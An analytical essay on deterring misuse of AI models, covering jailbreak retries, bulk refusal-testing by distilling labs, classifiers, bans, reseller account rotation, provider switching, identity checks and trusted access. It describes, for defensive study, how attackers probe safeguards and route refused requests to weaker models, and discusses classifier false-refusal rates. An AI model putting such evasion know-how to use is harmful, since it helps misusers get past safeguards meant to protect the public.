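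If refusals deterred people over time, attempts should decline as models get stricter. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from several collections. In the WildChat portion, the models' replies became noticeably less toxic in June 2023, after what was probably an update, and mostly stayed that way. The toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against strong deterrence, because average toxicity doesn't measure the number of users. If half the polite users and half the abusive ones had left, the average would have stayed the same.

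Creo and colleagues also found that jailbreak attempts were, by their measures, barely more complex than ordinary conversation. By contrast, robbing a bank, to which they compare jailbreaking, takes far more planning than making a withdrawal. Their result is partly due to their definition, which counts any exchange in which both sides were toxic as a successful jailbreak, whatever the user intended. Even so, the result suggests that a first attempt at misuse takes little more effort than normal use.

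### Attack contests

The same collections include about 78,000 conversations from two public events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where participants tried to make models misbehave. Creo and colleagues read a sample from these events and from a site for sharing conversations. In most of it, people asked general questions or explored what the system could do, probably in preparation, rather than attempting a jailbreak. Counting every message at such an event as an attack would greatly overstate attack volume.

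Prizes would distort the numbers further. In the earlier model, a prize raises g, the gain from a success, while the organisers' permission removes any penalty. A contest can therefore draw thousands of attempts at something that nobody would otherwise request. Its results help estimate how often a determined person succeeds, but they are a poor guide to how many people would try without the prize, unless the real misuse is worth a similar amount of money.

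### Testing refusals in bulk

Some attackers retry to find out what the model will allow, then use what they learn on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a case in its account of *illicit distillation*, the covert, unauthorised harvesting of one AI model's answers to train another. An AI lab wanted to extract Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to protect from copying. The lab sent over twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

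Even if only one technique in a thousand had worked, the lab would have come away with 12, though a provider that judged the test by its success rate would have been reassured. The test was also tiny compared with these campaigns. Anthropic reports that the largest it has measured, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 250 times the size of the whole test. Finding a technique that works at that scale is worth thousands of refusals.

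A technique that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version of a request again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who needed a thousand tries for the first success would need about five on average for each later one.

Bulk testers also don't have to take a defender's word, because they can measure what the model does. After 300 refusals in a row, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that a technique works less than 1 per cent of the time. A published rule that the model doesn't enforce will therefore deter few people who test the model. A model that refuses reliably can deter them without any announcement, though only until the next update gives them a reason to test again. Anthropic says that as its measures improved, the labs developed new techniques.

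Providers can make testing less informative by hiding the refusal. Anthropic at first did this with Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop frontier AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic soon reversed the decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff", because users should be able to see which safeguards are in place. If a refusal is hidden, a tester has to check the quality of every answer, but an honest user may unknowingly rely on a worse one.

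### Classifiers, retry limits and false refusals

Franco's tests left out the filters and monitoring that normally surround a commercial model. A classifier that screens requests or answers can make retries much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model complies on 2 per cent of tries and a classifier misses 5 per cent of the resulting answers. If the two fail independently, the chance of success per try drops to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries drops from 87 to 10 per cent. An attacker would need 20 times as many tries as before. If the classifier instead detects the subject reliably however the user phrases the request, retrying doesn't help.

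Classifiers also stop people who mean no harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. When they triggered, a less capable model answered instead. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced the number of false alarms, but the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models. The model itself seems to block fewer harmless requests than the classifiers do. In Fable 5's system card, which covers its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas its usage policy covers.

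Safeguards that trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average can still raise many false alarms. If they triggered in 4 per cent of sessions and one session in a thousand involved real misuse, at least 97 per cent of the alarms would be false. The false alarms would also be concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects such as biology and computer security, some of whom might encounter them daily.

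In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants rate correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals were about lack of knowledge, not misuse, so the result may not fully apply to refusals meant to prevent misuse. It does suggest that a provider that refuses too readily will face customer pressure to stop.

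A provider could also limit retries. In the Beta example, cutting a user off after three refusals would reduce the share of requests that eventually succeed from 91 per cent after 100 tries to 54 per cent. The effect on honest users depends on how often the service refuses them by mistake. Suppose each honest user sends 100 harmless requests a month, and the provider suspends anyone with three refusals in that time. The provider would suspend 88 per cent of honest users each month if the service wrongly refused 5 per cent of harmless requests, but 1.4 per cent if it wrongly refused 0.5 per cent.

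A short delay after each refusal would be gentler than a cap on refusals. A one-minute wait would hardly bother someone who gets two refusals a month, but it would stretch twelve thousand refusals over more than eight days on a single account. Like a cap, a delay applies to accounts rather than people, so it does little against anyone who can easily open more accounts.

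## Account bans, replacement accounts and switching between AI providers

Some banned users give up. Others open a new account, which is often possible but makes their next attempt slower and more expensive. The rest switch to another company's model or to one they can run themselves. A provider that sees only its own accounts can't easily tell people who gave up from people who switched.

Bans usually start when an automated system flags prohibited content or an unusual pattern, such as hundreds of accounts sending near-identical requests. Outsiders also supply leads, as when a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user who was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In more serious cases, investigators try to identify the organisation behind an account so that the company can close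 all of that organisation's accounts together. If Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. Banned users can appeal.

### What the number of bans measures

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. The table combines figures from its *Transparency Hub* (February 2025) and the updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

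| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day. Attempts at misuse may not have risen as much, because part of the increase could come from having more users, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside these totals. Anthropic also doesn't explain why bans fell by 37 per cent in early 2025.

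The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. The August 2025 update lists only breaches of the usage policy, while the January 2026 update adds breaches of the terms of service and supported-country rules. The total can therefore include accounts banned for harmless use in an unsupported country such as China, counted the same as accounts banned for ransomware. But the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the later jump.

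Faster detection can also raise the total number of banned accounts. Suppose 100 resellers each keep one account open at all times. If the provider takes six months to find an account, it bans about 100 of them in that time. If it takes three days and the resellers replace each account at once, it bans about 6,000. There are still 100 resellers, and they send nearly as many requests as before.

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports give a rough idea of how much of the increase in bans may come from enforcement. These reports tripled between the last two periods, from 5,005 to 15,079. Most of the 2026 reports came from matching uploads against known images, so changes in judgement could affect the count less. If all misuse had tripled and Anthropic had caught the same share of it, there would have been about 4.4 million bans instead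 of 11.4 million. The comparison is crude because different kinds of misuse can grow at different rates, and because Anthropic went from describing the count as pieces of content to describing it as reports.

OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases and count networks of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Counting networks avoids treating each replacement account as a new attacker, but the total leaves out everyone OpenAI banned without writing a case study. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's total, because one network may have a single account and another thousands. According to Anthropic, Google has published a tracker on a narrower subject, threats from illicit distillation.

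To find out whether bans deter people, a provider would need to know how many banned users come back. Neither Anthropic's totals nor OpenAI's include that figure. A provider could link new accounts to old ones through payment details and usage patterns, but it would miss the people who hide best and wrongly count them as deterred. For borderline cases, it could randomly assign users to a warning or a suspension, much as the department stores did with shoplifters, and compare how many in each group broke the rules again.

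### What reversals reveal about mistakes

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about one in 270. That would be the error rate if everyone it banned by mistake had appealed and won. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans.

The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a reseller with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal when one closes, while an honest customer may have work stored in theirs. But some honest people won't bother to appeal over a free account, and reviewers can reject valid appeals. The published figures can't show where the true number is between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or whether it is in that range at all.

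The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more generous, or more of the people appealing may have had a good case. Some reversals may also have returned hijacked accounts to their owners, in which case the original bans stopped real misuse.

Mistaken bans do the most harm to people with only one account. An honest user loses access until an appeal succeeds, while a reseller moves customers to another account.

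### The accounts banned for cyber misuse

The totals also don't distinguish serious misuse from minor breaches. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. Of these, 560 (67 per cent) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

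Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. More capable models would also raise the scores, even if the same people were making the same requests, because the model's contribution counts towards the total. Bans could also raise the average risk, while reducing the number of attackers, if they drove away casual misusers and left the determined ones. The study can't test this because it treats every account as a separate actor, so someone who returned after a ban would appear as two people.

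### Replacing thousands of accounts

The best evidence on replacement comes from other AI labs' illicit distillation of Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese labs reach it through resellers that open accounts under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

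By September, Anthropic had caught the same labs again. In February it had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and it now attributed over 12.1 million to the lab in 14 days of July. Moonshot's figure rose from 3.4 million in the February announcement to over 23 million for May to July. The growth is uncertain because Anthropic may have become better at recognising this traffic and didn't say in February how long each campaign lasted. Still, the earlier bans didn't end the labs' access.

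Alibaba's campaign was much larger, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet networks. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the labs were apparently buying from the same suppliers.

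These attributions rest on Anthropic's records, and the company has an interest in the subject because it competes with these labs and argues for restricting chip exports to China. Qian (2026) objects in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House misread the resellers as a tool of a few labs, when the resellers also serve students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. If so, many of the 24,000 accounts probably served other customers too. The objection doesn't weaken the evidence that suppliers can replace accounts in bulk.

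The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The averages below are approximate because Anthropic gives several of the figures as minimums.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 771,000 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
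| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, but one that sends six looks like an ordinary customer. A daily limit on each account would have hampered Alibaba but hardly affected Moonshot. Spreading requests so thinly requires many more accounts, however. At Moonshot's rate, Alibaba would have needed more than half a million accounts to send 3 million requests in a day.

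A ban also can't undo work that the user has finished, so an account that lasts a day is enough for a user whose task is short. Anthropic found a reseller's account, linked to an account farm it had already banned, that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days for more than a dozen customers. One of them drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour.

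An immediate ban can also deprive the provider of information. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the whole process from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic learned how quickly MiniMax adapted, but MiniMax kept collecting answers during that time.

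### The price of another account

How much a ban adds to the cost of misuse depends on the price of a new account and how many requests the account handles before the provider closes it. Reliable prices for Claude accounts are hard to find, but prices are available for some of the components.

Many services ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone. A University of Cambridge index tracks what sellers charge to receive these codes for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost* reports average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. An AI account may also need a payment card and a plausible internet connection. Okta, which sells log-in software, found someone asking $40 for a ready-made account on an AI video service, but the seller was a fraud. The only price Qian gives for getting past an identity check is not for an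 AI account. Black-market sellers charged under $30 for iris scans that Worldcoin, a digital identity project, used to tell people apart.

Suppose a provider closes each account after a week. The table shows how much replacing the accounts adds to the cost of each request at the lowest and highest levels of use above.

| Price of a new account | 860 requests a day | 6 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
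| 10 cents | 0.002 cents | 0.2 cents |
| $30 | 0.5 cents | 71 cents |

If a replacement account costs 10 cents, a ban costs users almost nothing, whether they send hundreds of requests a day or only a few. At $30, bans still hardly matter to someone who sends hundreds of requests a day, but they make it expensive to avoid detection by sending only a few. Bans therefore work best with measures that catch heavily used accounts quickly. Catching an account after one day instead of seven would make replacement seven times as expensive per request.

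Resellers' prices may also indicate how difficult bans make unauthorised access. If bans made it difficult, resellers would probably charge more than the official price. Qian reports that they can charge as little as a tenth of that price, and Okta found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent.

Those discounts make evasion look easier than it is, because customers often don't get what they pay for. Resellers collect free trial credits, split one subscription between several people and sometimes pay with stolen cards. They can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the official service. Some developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling customers' conversations, though nobody has verified how common this is.

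People who buy from resellers mostly want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes the same point about academics, attributing the market to regional restrictions and to prices that students and individual researchers can't afford. Much of this demand is unrelated to harmful requests, but these buyers help pay for infrastructure that people with harmful requests can use.

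Resellers also protect their customers from bans. If a provider closes an account, the reseller sends the customer's next request through another. Okta notes that some resellers offer customer support for disruptions, and Qian reports that a replacement proxy can be running within hours. The reseller pays for the new account and spreads the cost over all its customers, so the person whose request caused the ban may lose nothing. In that case, the ban adds little to k, the attacker's cost per attempt in the earlier model.

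Software for this purpose is easy to get. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that resellers mostly use two legitimate open-source programs that spread requests over many accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other software can use. Of these, 93 per cent began in 2026, though the count would miss older projects that had disappeared from the web. The projects contained 1,588 separate routes to AI services, 19 per cent of which could choose or rotate between accounts. On most of the other routes, a ban would probably interrupt the service until somebody supplied a new account, so bans may still stop less organised users.

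### Moving to another model

Banned users may also switch to a different model. Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters, of whom 20 give up, 50 return under new names and 30 switch to a model that is half as useful to them. Fraud falls from 100 units to 65, but the provider sees only 50 because its records don't include fraud committed with the other model.

In a case that Anthropic investigated in May 2026, the operator of a platform both replaced banned accounts and switched to other providers. The platform gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to American models. A classifier had blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developers had already set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned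 the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude.

The ban delayed this platform by a few days, while the classifier led its developers to stop sending Claude some of the most dangerous requests. How much harm that prevented depends on how useful the other models were, which Anthropic doesn't report. Claude also kept helping to edit the chikungunya research. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant harm, and similar work can lead to vaccines.

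Zhipu's behaviour is clearer evidence that safeguards can move misuse elsewhere. The lab tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models, starting with Anthropic's Fable. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Italian robbers likewise moved to bank branches without guards. In Zhipu's case, however, Opus 4.6 also belonged to Anthropic, so a provider that protects only its newest model may be sending attackers to its older ones.

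That can still reduce harm if the older model is much less capable. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help.

Operators sometimes use several AI providers to divide up their work, rather than to get around a refusal or ban. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps divided its work this way. It used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones during two weeks in April 2026. It used another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Claude almost never refused, since each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so closing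 the accounts was the main defence available. Anthropic also alerted the other companies, because a ban by one provider would have removed only part of the operation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's full October 2025 report describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If so, OpenAI's own video safeguards could not have blocked the resulting videos.

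Some attackers switch accounts by stealing them. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI service. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters switched to their victims' API keys as soon as they found the keys. The victim pays for the attacker's requests and appears to have sent them. Closing the account stops the attacker temporarily but also cuts off an honest customer, who may still be dealing with the break-in.

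People can avoid bans altogether by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Some people modify such models to remove their refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three hacking forums and collected 32 listings that together mentioned 61 of these uncensored models. About 20 of the listings promoted ready-made applications, for purposes such as writing malicious code. In the rest, users explained how to set up a model at home as an alternative to paying for a criminal service.

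Thirty-two listings suggest only modest interest on these forums, but someone who downloads a model doesn't need to post about it. The study also doesn't show that any of these people had been banned by a mainstream provider. Even so, banning an attacker prevents little harm if they can download a model that does the job almost as well. Distillation could narrow the gap between downloadable and mainstream models, and Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Banned users may therefore later turn to models produced by labs that are themselves evading bans.

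### Identity checks

When bans are weak because accounts are easy to replace, a provider can make new accounts harder to get. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A ban then applies to a person's documents and face as well as to an email address, so a banned user needs another person's identity or a convincing forgery to return.

Ways to pass identity checks are for sale. Qian describes AI-generated documents and deepfakes that can pass remote checks, and agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. These methods should still cost more than a phone verification code. Recruitment also creates victims, since criminals can reuse a recruit's face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts in that person's name.

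Asking everybody for identification would burden many honest users, including people without suitable documents and people with good reasons for privacy. Checking only suspicious accounts avoids most of this burden, but it depends on the same detection systems already used to decide whom to ban. Identity checks don't help with stolen keys, because the account's real owner may have passed every check.

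Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which tie a log-in to a physical device, and says it hasn't yet seen them used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey technology, and few services require passkeys, so fraudsters have had little reason to find a way round them. Okta also suggests replacing permanent API keys with codes that expire quickly, which would make stolen credentials less valuable to resellers.

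### Trusted access

Providers can also reserve the most dangerous capabilities for approved users. Under a *trusted-access programme*, the provider refuses sensitive requests by default, and people with a legitimate need apply for an exception. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic handles higher-risk requests that could help either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, so that security professionals can keep using its models for defence. Anthropic now argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably infer a person's intent from a technical question.

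This makes a ban harder to recover from. An ordinary user can open a new account with a new email address, but an approved researcher would need another institution to vouch for them. It also lets honest specialists avoid the false alarms that classifiers cause in their fields.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access helps. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. But the group stole ordinary API keys from an AI company during the campaign, and Anthropic reports that others have targeted trusted-access programmes and outside evaluators. Each approved organisation gives attackers another place to steal access from.

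Approving a user also doesn't establish that their project is safe. The scientists behind the chikungunya application worked for real institutions in a recognised field of research, so a programme that checked only credentials might have admitted them. Anthropic became suspicious because they proposed to make a virus more dangerous and to do the work at a military institute. A programme would have to review such details for each project and keep enough records of approved users' activity to detect when a project changes.
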